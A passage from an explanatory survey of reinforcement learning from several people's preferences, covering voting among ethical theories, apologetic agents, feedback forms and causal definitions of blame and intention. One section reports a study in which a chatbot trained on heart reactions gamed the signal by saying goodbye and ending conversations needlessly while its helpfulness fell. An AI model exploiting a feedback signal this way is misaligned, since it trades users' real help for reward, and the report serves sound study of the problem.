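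- a "naive" agent that pools all the comparisons to train one reward model
- MORAL, which learns its rewards from demonstrations
- PbMORL, which trains one model on everyone's comparisons but produces a set of policies
- FPbRL, which combines the teachers' rewards with a fairness rule.

LEMUR came closest to an agent trained on the teachers' true rewards. The utilitarian and naive agents hardly improved. MORAL improved at first in two environments but got worse in one of them. The group attributes this decline to MORAL's rewards staying fixed while the agent's behaviour changed.

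The measure of success gives LEMUR an advantage over methods that produce a single policy, because each teacher's score is the return of the best policy in the set for that teacher. If one policy returned 10 for the first teacher and 0 for the second, and another did the reverse, the set would score 10 for both teachers. A single policy that returned 6 for each teacher would score only 6 for both. The results therefore show that LEMUR can find a good policy for each teacher, but not that any one of its policies is a good compromise between them.

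PbMORL is a fairer comparison because it also had six policies to choose from, and LEMUR's lead over it is smaller. Hypervolume measures how much of the range of possible returns a set of policies covers. LEMUR's hypervolume was about 60% higher in Hopper, a running task, but in the other three environments the difference was within one standard deviation.

Each teacher normally answered 3,900 questions, but LEMUR learnt adequate policies from 260. It also performed reasonably well with three or four teachers, and when up to 15% of the answers were wrong. In the main tests, the learner was given the exact weights each simulated teacher placed on the environment's hidden rewards, which real people could not easily provide. The group reports that LEMUR still found good compromises with a simpler reward model that doesn't use these weights.

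Two members of the research team also acted as teachers, one preferring fast running and the other calm movement. Each answered 200 questions about short videos in under half an hour. The robot took long, bounding strides when trained only on the answers of the teacher who preferred speed. With only the other teacher's answers, it crouched and covered less ground. LEMUR learnt a policy between the two. This shows that the method can work with human answers, but the teachers knew how the method worked and had been told to disagree.

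### Letting ethical theories vote

All these methods eventually add up rewards, which makes sense only if the rewards have comparable scales. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) considers a case where they may not. Its agent is unsure which ethical theory is correct and has a credence, or degree of confidence, in each, with the credences summing to 1. A utilitarian theory counts all harm, whereas a deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, might count only the harm the agent itself causes. The agent could weight each theory's rewards by its credence, but nothing establishes how much utilitarian harm equals one broken rule.

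Ecoffet and Lehman propose instead that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, a principle they call proportional say. The agent can follow it by holding a vote among the theories. One of their voting rules, variance voting, comes from moral philosophy, and *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) devotes a chapter to it. For each theory, the rule subtracts the theory's average score from each action's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. It then multiplies these adjusted scores by the theory's credence, adds them up for each action across theories, and selects the action with the highest total.

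In one of their test cases, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people, ten in this example. The agent can push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or do nothing. The first two rows of the table give the theories' scores, and the remaining rows show a calculation for this single decision.

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
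| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Utilitarian vote | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| Deontological vote | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Total with equal credences | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

The agent switches the trolley, which is not the best option under either theory but is tolerable under both. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten would also multiply their standard deviation by ten, so the votes and the decision would stay the same. Simply averaging the scores would also favour switching at first (−1.5, against −2.5 for pushing and −5 for doing nothing). But after the deontological scores were multiplied by ten, the averages would be −6 for switching, −20.5 for pushing and −5 for doing nothing, so the agent would do nothing.

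The new fault is that an option every theory ranks last can change the result. In another test case, the agent can divert the trolley towards one person or let it hit ten. Diverting scores −1 under both theories, while doing nothing scores −10 under the utilitarian theory and 0 under the deontological one. With credences of 0.6 in the utilitarian theory and 0.4 in the deontological one, the totals are 0.2 for diverting and −0.2 for doing nothing, so the agent diverts the trolley. Adding a "doomsday" button, with a utilitarian score of −300 and a deontological score of −10, changes the totals to 0.68 for diverting and 0.73 for doing nothing, so the agent lets the trolley hit ten people.

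This happens because the doomsday button widens the utilitarian scale far more than the deontological one. The difference between one victim and ten is small next to 300, so most of the utilitarian theory's influence goes toward opposing a button that would have lost anyway. Removing options that rank worse under every theory would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman do not see how to extend that remedy to more complicated ones.

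Arrow's theorem implies that no deterministic voting rule can have all three of these desirable properties: no single theory dictates the result, the rule never chooses an action when every theory prefers another, and an irrelevant option cannot change the winner. Variance voting lacks the third property.

Ecoffet and Lehman's other rule, Nash voting, is immune to the doomsday button. Each theory has a budget of votes for or against actions, and a voting policy trained by reinforcement learning determines how to spend it. When there is only one decision, the best policy is to spend the whole budget on the theory's preferred action, however slight the preference. The theory with the higher credence then always wins, so the agent never switches the trolley in the first test case. When the same budget had to cover two trolley decisions, the policies began to save votes for the more serious one.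 Training was often unstable, and Ecoffet and Lehman worry that a policy could learn to create emergencies that exhaust the other theories' budgets.

Variance voting can be applied to longer tasks by replacing each immediate score with the total the theory can expect from that action onwards. The estimate has to assume that the vote will also decide later actions. Otherwise it would overrate risky actions by assuming that the theory alone decides what happens next. The standard deviation is an average over all the situations the agent meets, so a theory has more influence when its scores for the available actions differ more than usual. With the standard deviations fixed, the rule is a weighted sum, so it still cannot select a compromise like the (4, 4) policy from the opening example.

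### Language models with several rewards

Developers of language models face the same disagreements. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains one reward model on everybody's comparisons, much as LEMUR's naive agent does. Two earlier alternatives let users set the trade-off between rewards. Rewarded soups, from 2023, trains a copy of the model on each reward, then averages the copies' parameters in whatever proportions a user wants. Rewards-in-Context, from 2024, trains a single model on text labelled with its reward scores, so that a user can request a combination of scores in the prompt.

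Both methods require someone to specify the trade-off. Variational preference learning, also from 2024, estimates it from a few of the user's own comparisons, which it condenses into a hidden description of that user. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that their method doesn't use such descriptions but needs more data for each new person. They also contrast their method with MaxMin-RLHF, also from 2024, which groups people by their preferences but trains one policy for all the groups.

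A language model can often follow a different policy for each user, because it can hold a separate conversation with each one. A delivery robot is less able to do this, because its behaviour affects everyone who shares the pavement with it.

### When an average suits nobody

Averaging people's scores can lead the agent to choose a policy that nobody accepts. Suppose two equally large groups score three policies (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), and each group accepts only policies that it scores at 7 or more. The averages are 5, 5 and 6, so the agent chooses the third policy, the only one that both groups reject.

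Learning a single reward from people who disagree can also override a minority, especially if the agent pools their comparisons. Suppose that when a robot takes a short cut through a courtyard, 70% of residents gain 1 point each and the other 30% lose 3 points each. The average effect is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so a robot that averaged everyone's rewards would avoid the courtyard. But if people always choose the option they prefer, 70% of the comparisons favour the short cut, and a model trained on the pooled answers learns that it is good, because the comparisons don't record how strongly each person prefers an option. Averaging the rewards protects this minority only because its loss is so large. If they lost 2 points each, the average would be 0.1 and the robot would use the short cut.

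The poor results of LEMUR's utilitarian and naive agents partly support the objection, because they show that combining two opposed sets of preferences into one reward can leave an agent with little to learn from. But both teachers answered the same number of questions, so the experiment does not show what happens to a minority.

If people can be served separately, giving each group its own policy avoids the problem. For example, the robot could ring the bell at one house and leave parcels quietly at another. Separate policies cannot settle a disagreement over whether the robot should use the courtyard, because it cannot both use it and stay out. They also help only the groups that the algorithm detects, and detecting small groups does little to improve a measure such as representativeness.

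FPbRL chooses a shared policy using a fairness rule, the generalised Gini, which ranks the groups' returns and gives lower ones more weight. With weights of two-thirds and one-third, policies with returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10) each score 3.3 and one with (4, 4) scores 4, so the rule can select a compromise that no ordinary weighted sum would. In Adikari and colleagues' tests, FPbRL failed to close the drawer and made little progress in the other three environments. LEMUR's scoring puts any single policy at a disadvantage, but that does not explain why FPbRL learnt so little. The rule also needs the groups' returns to be on comparable scales, or it may give a group extra weight merely because its units produce lower scores.

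Variance voting removes the differences in scale, and a town could use it as an explicit rule for combining groups' preferences by setting each group's credence to its share of the population. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a survey of the people affected could supply the credences. The rule can protect a minority that has a few strong concerns. Suppose the robot meets ten equally common situations, with two options in each. A 70% majority cares equally about all ten, while a 30% minority cares only about the courtyard. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the minority's vote on the courtyard √10 (about 3.2) times as strong per person. Its total of 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95 beats the majority's 0.7, so the robot stays out. A minority that cared equally about all ten situations and disagreed with the majority on each would lose every vote.

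## Learning from complaints and corrections during use

The methods in the last two sections learn people's priorities from answers and demonstrations collected for training. A robot in use will also meet people who provided none of this data, and their feedback is more likely to be a shout or a frown than a comparison of two trajectories. The robot then has to work out what people object to and change its behaviour, preferably without retraining.

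### An agent that apologises

Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023), in *AI apology*, built a simulated agent that checks after each action whether the user is upset. If so, the agent looks for something it has just done that could explain the reaction, apologises for it and changes its priorities.

The agent's task is to collect rubbish from a living room and return home. It should also avoid leaving the table out of place or running over the cat's tail. It earns 50 points for finishing and loses 1 per step, 50 for displacing the table and 50 for hurting the cat, though it can cancel the table penalty by moving the table back. In both test rooms, every route that completes the task displaces the table or hurts the cat. The easy route displaces the table in the first room and hurts the cat in the second.

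The agent trains for 4,000 episodes under eight settings of its priorities, then stops learning. From then on, complaints only change which of its learned behaviours it uses.

Detecting displeasure is trivial here, because the agent can read the simulated user's mood directly. The agent has a list of bad states, one for each objective, and blames itself for an objective if that objective entered its bad state at the step when the user became upset. It then fills in an apology template that acknowledges the user's displeasure, explains which impact caused it and promises to avoid that impact in future. It apologises at most once per episode. If it has already given the objective priority, it admits that it cannot improve.

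The change in behaviour comes from a lexicographic ordering with thresholds. The agent caps each objective's return at its threshold, then compares the capped returns for the task first, then the table, then the cat. It uses the full returns only to break ties. If a threshold is at or below the worst possible return, every policy reaches it, so that objective has no effect on the comparison of capped returns. An apology raises the threshold of the harmed objective to its maximum. Judging from the results, it also removes the task and any objective that nobody has complained about from this comparison.

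Suppose the agent in the second room has learned a short route that returns (47, 0, −50) for task, table and cat, and a detour that returns (35, −50, 0).

| Complaints so far | Thresholds | Short route, capped | Detour, capped | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (35, 0, −50) | (35, 0, −50) | (35, −50, −50) | Short route |
| Cat | (−1000, −50, 0) | (−1000, −50, −50) | (−1000, −50, 0) | Detour |
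| Cat, then table | (−1000, 0, 0) | (−1000, 0, −50) | (−1000, −50, 0) | Short route |

After the second complaint, the agent goes back to running over the cat, because the table comes first in its fixed order. The agent has learned from the complaints that the user minds both impacts, but not which is worse.

Harland and colleagues tested users who objected to the table, the cat or both, with ten trials of ten episodes for each of the eight starting settings. The table below shows the total number of apologies (out of a possible 800) and the average change in behaviour (in percentage points) across the settings.

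| Room | User objects to | Apologies | Accurate | Table spared | Cat spared | Task finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Table | 345 | 93% | +51 | −14 | −44 |
| First | Cat | 86 | 23% | 0 | +8 | −3 |
| First | Both | 345 | 44% | +60 | −14 | −46 |
| Second | Table | 12 | 92% | +15 | −14 | +1 |
| Second | Cat | 78 | 99% | −84 | +85 | −9 |
| Second | Both | 800 | 99% | +15 | −14 | +1 |

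(The published averages for two of these users are only 9% and 24%, because they count settings with no apologies as 0% accurate.)

The method worked best for the user in the second room who cared only about the cat. The agent displaced the table instead, which this user did not mind. In the first room, it spared the table mostly by abandoning the rubbish, because it had never learnt the longer route that would have let it finish the task without displacing the table. The group considers it desirable for an agent to give up its task when the harm is serious enough, but few people would want it to do so to protect a table. For the user in the second room who objected to both impacts, the agent apologised in every episode but kept hurting the cat.

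The blame rule relies on timing, which is adequate only because nobody else acts in these rooms. If a child pushed the table while the robot was passing, showing that the robot was not to blame would require a causal test of the kind described in the next section. The rule also makes no use of the times when the user did not complain, although Harland and colleagues suggest using this evidence. If the table has often been out of place without upsetting the user, the next complaint is probably about something else.

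### Switching between policies learnt in advance

Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose a more gradual version. The agent learns a set of Pareto-optimal policies before deployment and starts with a default one. It then interprets the user's facial expressions and other reactions, updates its estimate of the user's priorities and switches to the policy that fits them best. It can store a profile for each user. One suggested update changes the priority of objective i by

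αᵢ ζ (observed return − ideal return) − τᵢ,

where ζ is the user's reaction (negative for displeasure), αᵢ sets the size of the change and τᵢ is a threshold. Suppose the delivery robot has delivered all ten parcels it should have but broken one plate, and the user's reaction is −2. With α at 1 and τ at 0.5, the priority of crockery changes by (−2)(−1) − 0.5 = 1.5 and that of parcels by 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Taken literally, the formula also lowers every priority when the user does not react at all, so a working version would probably have to ignore changes smaller than τ instead of subtracting it.

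The agent could switch directly to the best policy for the new priorities or move towards it through neighbouring policies. Small steps may look steadier to the user, but they delay large changes.

The proposal included no experiments, and the group does not appear to have published a test of it since. *AI Apology*, an undated project page from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a doctoral project to design, implement and evaluate an apologetic agent. Such methods are also needed for language models. *Spectral Souping* (2026) points out that it is difficult to estimate a user's weights while also training a policy for them in a limited number of steps.

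Switching policies cannot help if a resident objects to something that is not among the objectives, such as noise. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tests FLEX, a system that uses corrections in ordinary language to edit the features a robot takes into account. Twelve people gave a series of corrections to a simulated robot arm. By the end of the series, FLEX had learnt the intended reward, while the other methods tested got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. The researchers showed participants the movement they were supposed to want, so the study tested how well people can convey a preference they have been given.

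### What each form of feedback conveys

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a common distinction between explicit feedback, which people give deliberately, and implicit feedback, such as facial expressions. A frown takes no effort but does not show what the agent did wrong. Other forms of feedback convey more information, but each is prone to its own errors.

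| Form | What the robot learns | What it may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or disapproval | Whether one action is acceptable | It does not learn how serious a fault is or what to do instead |
| Correction | An acceptable action for this situation | It may treat every other action as unacceptable |
| Demonstration | What a person would do here | It may treat harmless differences as faults |
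| Ranking of two actions | Which action is safer | It may accept the safer action when both are harmful |
| Explanation | Which consideration matters | It does not learn how much that consideration matters |

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the robot choose which form to request and where. Their robot knows its task but initially assumes that none of its actions has harmful side effects. It groups similar situations, such as those with a vase on a carpet and those with a vase on a hard floor, and asks more questions in the groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions most. It then requests the form f with the highest score:

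ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √(log t / n(f)).

Here ψ is the probability that the person will respond in this form, and C is the effort the response takes. V is the mismatch remaining between the feedback and the robot's model after training. The paper calls V information gain, although a larger V lowers the score. The second term favours forms that the robot has seldom received. In that term, t is the current round number and n is the number of times the person has used the form, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

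Suppose a person answers requests for approval 90% of the time, at a cost of 1 and with a remaining mismatch of 0.6. The first term is 0.9/(0.6 × 1) = 1.5. If the person answers requests for corrections 60% of the time, at a cost of 2 and with a remaining mismatch of 0.1, the first term is 0.6/(0.1 × 2) = 3. The robot would ask for a correction unless it had used corrections much more often than approval.

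In four simulated environments, the method incurred similar or lower side-effect penalties than the methods it was compared with. Avoiding side effects raised the task cost. In city navigation, where the robot could damage grass, the average task cost was 49.2, compared with 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51.4 for one that was given the penalties from the start. For pushing a box, the costs were 46.2, 39.8 and 44.6, respectively.

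Corrections were the most effective single form of feedback, but they require someone to watch the robot constantly. Asking for demonstrations before corrections worked better in the box-pushing task, while asking for corrections first worked better in a room with vases. These results depend on immediate and accurate feedback, most of which was simulated, and the researchers leave a user study for future work.

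### A complaint with two explanations

Suppose the delivery robot squeezes between a crockery stall and a pushchair, and a woman shouts at it. She may be worried about the crockery, the child or both. The robot came too close to both at the same moment, so it cannot use the timing of her shout to work out which. Asking "Should I avoid doing that again?" would not help either, because she would say yes in all three cases.

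A better question separates the two objectives: "Would you mind if I passed this close to the crockery with nobody nearby?" Suppose the three explanations are equally likely at first, and she has a 90% chance of objecting when the robot neglects something she cares about and a 10% chance otherwise.

| | Crockery only | Child only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the complaint | 33% | 33% | 33% |
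| She objects to passing close to the crockery alone | 47% | 5% | 47% |
| She does not object to passing close to the pushchair alone | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The robot needs to ask both questions, because her first answer doesn't show whether she also cares about the child. Asking which of the two manoeuvres is worse would reveal her priority, but she could answer that question even if she objected to both.

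*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a related ambiguity in demonstrations. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The system measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which a demonstrator does or does not control that feature. When a relevant feature varies suspiciously, the robot says it is uncertain about that feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. It then gives more weight to the new demonstrations for that feature and to the old ones for the rest.

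In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, requests in which the robot named the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Requests without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and requests made after the robot had shown its current behaviour made it worse by 0.016. People apparently could not work out what the robot had learned wrongly just by watching it. The gain from naming the feature was statistically significant but small, and the robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it. Merker and colleagues used the special weighting only when the robot had named a feature, so the main comparison combines the effects of the request and the weighting.

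### Late, rare and insincere feedback

If a stallholder discovered a broken plate an hour after the robot had left, an agent that blames whatever changed when the user became upset would find no explanation or the wrong one. Insincere complaints are also a problem for the apologetic agent, because it never withdraws a priority it has granted. Someone could permanently keep the robot out of a public courtyard by pretending to be upset whenever it entered.

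In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a language model on the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can leave. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the lack of one is weak evidence about whether a reply was good. Users also tend not to give hearts to refusals, even appropriate ones, and some feedback is adversarial. The researchers therefore kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and added the predicted chance of a heart as a third objective.

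With a weight of 0.3 on hearts, the model received 28% more hearts in a live test, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also learnt to say goodbye more often, raising the share of replies containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%. Such replies were twice as likely as average to earn a heart, since people often leave one at the end of a conversation. The model sometimes ended conversations for no reason. It asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, which is a particular concern for an agent that needs to ask questions to understand complaints. A weight of 0.1 produced 9.7% more hearts and lowered the helpfulness score by about 4%. Keeping the objectives separate made it possible to see this trade-off and reduce the weight, but did not stop the model from exploiting the signal.

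### Apologies without a change in conduct

In a later review, also called *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) list 12 components of an apology. They distinguish between promising to improve, offering to repair the harm and following through on both. The 2023 agent promises to improve but does not offer to repair the harm, and in the second room it broke its promise to the user who objected to both impacts every time. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots based on language models can offer only rote apologies.

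In *Who's Sorry Now*, a preregistered study from 2025, 162 people compared apologies from chatbots and generally preferred those that explained the error. However, *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises experiments in which apologies, explanations and promises stopped restoring trust as violations accumulated, and in which a broken promise reduced trust in a robot more than simpler attempts at repair did. An agent should therefore check that it has a policy for sparing the cat before it promises to do so. In a user study on construction-style tasks, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that apologies only partially restored trust, and that pessimistic participants cared more about visible correction than about social expressions.

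A robot can regain people's confidence by performing well, without apologising. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 326 people bet real money on whether a robot would put a plastic bottle in the bin. Confidence dropped when the robot failed to grip the bottle or froze, but recovered after people had watched it succeed. The study measured confidence in the robot's competence, which may be easier to regain than trust that it will respect norms. An agent that relies on complaints can also miss mistakes that people don't notice. When the robot threw away a reusable thermos instead of the bottle, 42% of the people who saw it thought it had succeeded.

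## Cause, blame and intention in a causal model

Showing that a child moved the table and the robot did not requires working out where the table would have been if the robot had acted differently. A structural causal model provides a way to calculate this. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) use such models to separate whether an act caused an outcome, how much blame it deserves, and whether the agent intended the outcome. An act can meet one of these tests without meeting the others.

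### A model of a broken plate

Suppose the delivery robot takes a short cut through the market stall and a plate breaks. A small model of this needs four variables, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no: the robot is late (L), the plate stands at the edge of the table (E), the robot takes the short cut (S), and the plate breaks (B). Two equations connect them:

S = L
B = S ∧ E

The robot takes the short cut exactly when it is late, and the plate breaks exactly when the robot takes the short cut and the plate is at the edge. L and E are exogenous, meaning that factors outside the model determine them. A context is a set of values for the exogenous variables. In the context where L and E are both 1, the equations give S = 1 and then B = 1. The models in this section contain no loops, so every context has exactly one solution.

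An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Setting S to 0, written S ← 0, gives B = 0. The robot is still late, because the intervention changes only S and the variables that depend on it. Likewise, if the stallholder had glued the plate to the table (B ← 0), the robot would still have taken the short cut. An equation in a causal model therefore has a direction, unlike an equation in algebra, which can be read either way.

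The simplest test of causation, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether the outcome would have happened without the act. Here it would not have, so the short cut caused the breakage. This is a claim about actual causation, which concerns one event on one occasion. "Short cuts through stalls break crockery" is a claim about a general tendency, and it could be true even if the wind had knocked this plate down.

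### A backup waiting in the wings

The but-for test fails when something else was ready to produce the same outcome. In a standard example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. Billy is standing by with a rock of his own and would have thrown it if Suzy had not. With ST for Suzy's throw, BT for Billy's and BS for the bottle shattering, the equations are

BT = 1 − ST
BS = ST ∨ BT

Suzy throws a rock, so Billy does not, and the bottle shatters. If we set ST, the variable for Suzy's throw, to 0, Billy throws and the bottle still shatters. Under the but-for test, Suzy's throw therefore did not cause the bottle to shatter, even though only she threw a rock.

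The definition that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl solves this by allowing some facts to stay as they were. Billy did not in fact throw. If he still does not throw when Suzy's throw is taken away, the bottle survives. In its current form, the definition says that X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in a model M with context u, under three conditions:

- **AC1.** Both the cause and the outcome happened: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
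- **AC2.** There is another value x′ for X, and a set W of variables with actual values w, such that changing X to x′ while holding W at w prevents the outcome: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies the first two conditions.

The symbol ⊨ means that what follows is true in that model and context, and ¬ means "not". X may be one event or several together. For Suzy, W contains only BT, held at 0. AC3 excludes irrelevant events from the cause. Without it, if a man dropped a lit cigarette and sneezed, the two events would together count as a cause of the fire.

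In a harder version, both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first. The children are interchangeable in a model that includes only the two throws and the bottle, so nothing in it identifies Suzy as the one who broke the bottle. Adding a variable for whether each child's rock hits the bottle solves this. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, and Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.

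| Change | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | no | shatters |
| Suzy does not throw | no | yes | shatters |
| Suzy does not throw, and Billy's rock still misses | no | no | survives |
| Billy does not throw | yes | no | shatters |

Suzy's throw counts as a cause because of the third row. Billy's throw does not count, because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle, and the bottle would have shattered even if Billy had not thrown, whichever facts we held fixed.

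### When two sufficient causes both occur

If lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down, the 2005 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition counts each as a cause. This version allows the variables in W to take values they did not actually have, so we can imagine that the arsonist dropped no match, and the fire then depends on the lightning. An extra condition limits this freedom by requiring that, with X at its actual value, the outcome still occurs if only some of the imagined changes are made or if other variables return to their actual values.

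*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) removed this freedom. The modified version, given above, allows W to be held only at its actual values. Since the match did fall, the forest would burn even without the lightning, and the same reasoning applies to the match. Neither event alone is therefore a cause, but the two together are, and each is "part of a cause".

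Halpern illustrates the difference with two companies that pollute a river. Company A dumps 100 kilograms, company B dumps 60, and the fish die.

| Amount that kills the fish | Causes in the 2005 version | Causes in the modified version |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B, each alone | A and B, each alone |
| 80 kg | A, and also B if A could have dumped an amount such as 50 kg | A |
| 50 kg | A and B, each alone | Only A and B together |

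The middle row shows the weakness of the older version, in which B's guilt depends on how much A might have dumped but did not. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the 2005 version counts the 17 people who voted for A as causes of the victory. More strangely, if a third candidate runs and receives no votes, it also counts the two people who voted for B as causes of A's victory. The modified version avoids this.

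This definition of cause has a drawback for attaching penalties to causes. If two robots knock a stall at the same moment, each hard enough to bring it down, neither is a cause on its own. A penalty for complete causes alone would apply to neither robot, so the penalty has to cover parts of causes too. Dividing the penalty between those parts is a separate problem.

### How much blame an act deserves

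Causation looks back at what happened. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness depends on what was likely before the agent acted. The agent is uncertain about the context and perhaps about the equations, so the definition starts from a probability for each combination of the two. From these one can calculate P(φ if a), the probability that the bad outcome φ follows when the agent does a. Compared with an alternative a′, the act raises the risk by

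δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′)).

The degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N,

where the extra cost is 0 if a′ costs no more than a. Costs can include effort, time, danger and distress. The number N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less costs excuse. The overall degree is the highest that any alternative gives.

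In one of the paper's cases, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five of them still die, and the sixth dies with a probability of 0.2. An agent who does nothing has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths, because no available act would have made them less likely. For the sixth death, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is also the degree of blameworthiness if pulling the lever has a cost of 0. If the cost were 2 and N were 10, the degree would be 0.8 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.64.

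Costs matter more when Bob can save Tom only by giving up his own life. Suppose Bob does nothing and Tom dies. Bob's choice changes the probability of Tom's death by 1, the largest possible difference, yet few people would blame him. If dying has a cost of 95, Bob's degree of blame is 5/100 = 0.05 when N is 100 and 0.905 when N is 1,000. Depending on N, Bob is either almost blameless or almost as blameworthy as if he had let Tom die to avoid a short walk.

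The safest alternative does not always determine the degree of blame. Suppose racing through the stall has a 0.5 probability of breaking a plate. Driving through slowly would reduce this to 0.1 at an extra cost of 1, and going round would reduce it to 0 at an extra cost of 4.

| Alternative to racing through | Reduction in risk | Blame if N = 5 | Blame if N = 10 | Blame if N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
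| Drive through slowly | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Go round | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

When N is 10, the robot's degree of blame is 0.36, and its main fault was failing to slow down. When N is 20, the degree is 0.40, and the robot should have gone round.

A reward for outcomes depends partly on luck, but none of these figures depends on whether a plate broke. People seem to make both kinds of judgement. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an act is largely by what the agent believed, but also consider what happened when judging how much punishment it deserves.

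A designer could easily overlook that the definition scores each outcome separately and ignores how serious it is. In the usual trolley problem, the agent can divert the trolley from five people on the main track to one on a side track. Someone who diverts it is blameworthy to degree 1 for the one death, and someone who does not is blameworthy to a degree of about 1 for the five, so the scores alone do not favour either choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that others might say "responsible" where they say "blameworthy".

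Backups are also a problem for δ, because it is a but-for test with probabilities. In a famous case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black was ready to persuade him to shoot Smith if he hadn't used poison. Jones's act is an actual cause of the death, by the same reasoning as for Suzy, and he intended the death. But if Black was certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend this result by pointing out that nobody is ever certain to succeed, so Jones always deserves some blame. That blame may be tiny, however. A robot scored only on this measure would have almost no reason to spare a plate that somebody else was about to smash. Requiring the robot to avoid being an actual cause as well would fix this problem.

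### What the agent was trying to do

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define an agent as intending an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act made no difference to that outcome. To test this, one fixes the outcome at the value the act would give it and checks whether some alternative act is then at least as good for the agent. The definition assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so its preferences determine the result.

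Suppose the agent in the trolley problem wants as few deaths as possible. Pulling the lever leads to one death. In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the side track.

| Case | Outcome held fixed | Deaths if the agent does not pull | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The five survive | 0 | yes |
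| Basic | The man dies | 6 | no |
| Loop | The trolley hits the man | 1 | yes |
| Loop | The man dies, though nothing hits him | 6 | no |
| Loop, with no separate variable for the hit | The man dies | 1 | yes |

In the basic case, the agent would still pull the lever if the man were going to die anyway, so his death is a side effect. In the loop case, the agent needs the trolley to hit him, which fits the common judgement that pulling the lever is harder to justify there. But whether the agent intended his death depends on whether the model distinguishes being hit from dying. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the last row is right for an agent who cannot imagine the man surviving the collision.

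The definition of intention has two refinements for difficult cases. A man who plants a bomb to kill two relatives would still plant it if either of them were sure to die anyway, since he wants the other dead too. The definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if settled whatever he did, would leave him no reason to act. If a patient dies during a risky operation, the surgeon meant to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death. Under the definition, the intended outcome is the best one the agent thought possible.

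The verdict on intention also depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. A man can save George, save both Tom and Jim but lose his new shoes, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and subtracts 1 for the trouble of any rescue. He saves George, because that is worth 9 to him and saving the other two is worth 8.5. He intended to save a life if the comparison is only with doing nothing, but he also intended to save his shoes if it is with saving Tom and Jim.

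The definition suggests a test for the household in Alcaraz's example, which may buy electricity from the grid only if it has drawn little from the shared pool. The test is whether the household would still leave electricity for its neighbours if it were allowed to buy from the grid regardless. A household that used its neighbours as a pretext for buying would not. However, applying the test requires knowing what the household values, and a trained agent may have no explicit record of its goals.

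The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) measures intention from the agent's policy alone. The agent's agency over an outcome in a given state is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities of that outcome under any policy. Its intention quotient is the amount by which its own policy raises the probability above the lowest value, divided by the agency. Suppose a car's probability of hitting a pedestrian is 0.8 under the policy most likely to hit them, 0.2 under the policy least likely to, and 0.65 under its own policy. Its agency is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and its intention quotient is (0.65 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.75.

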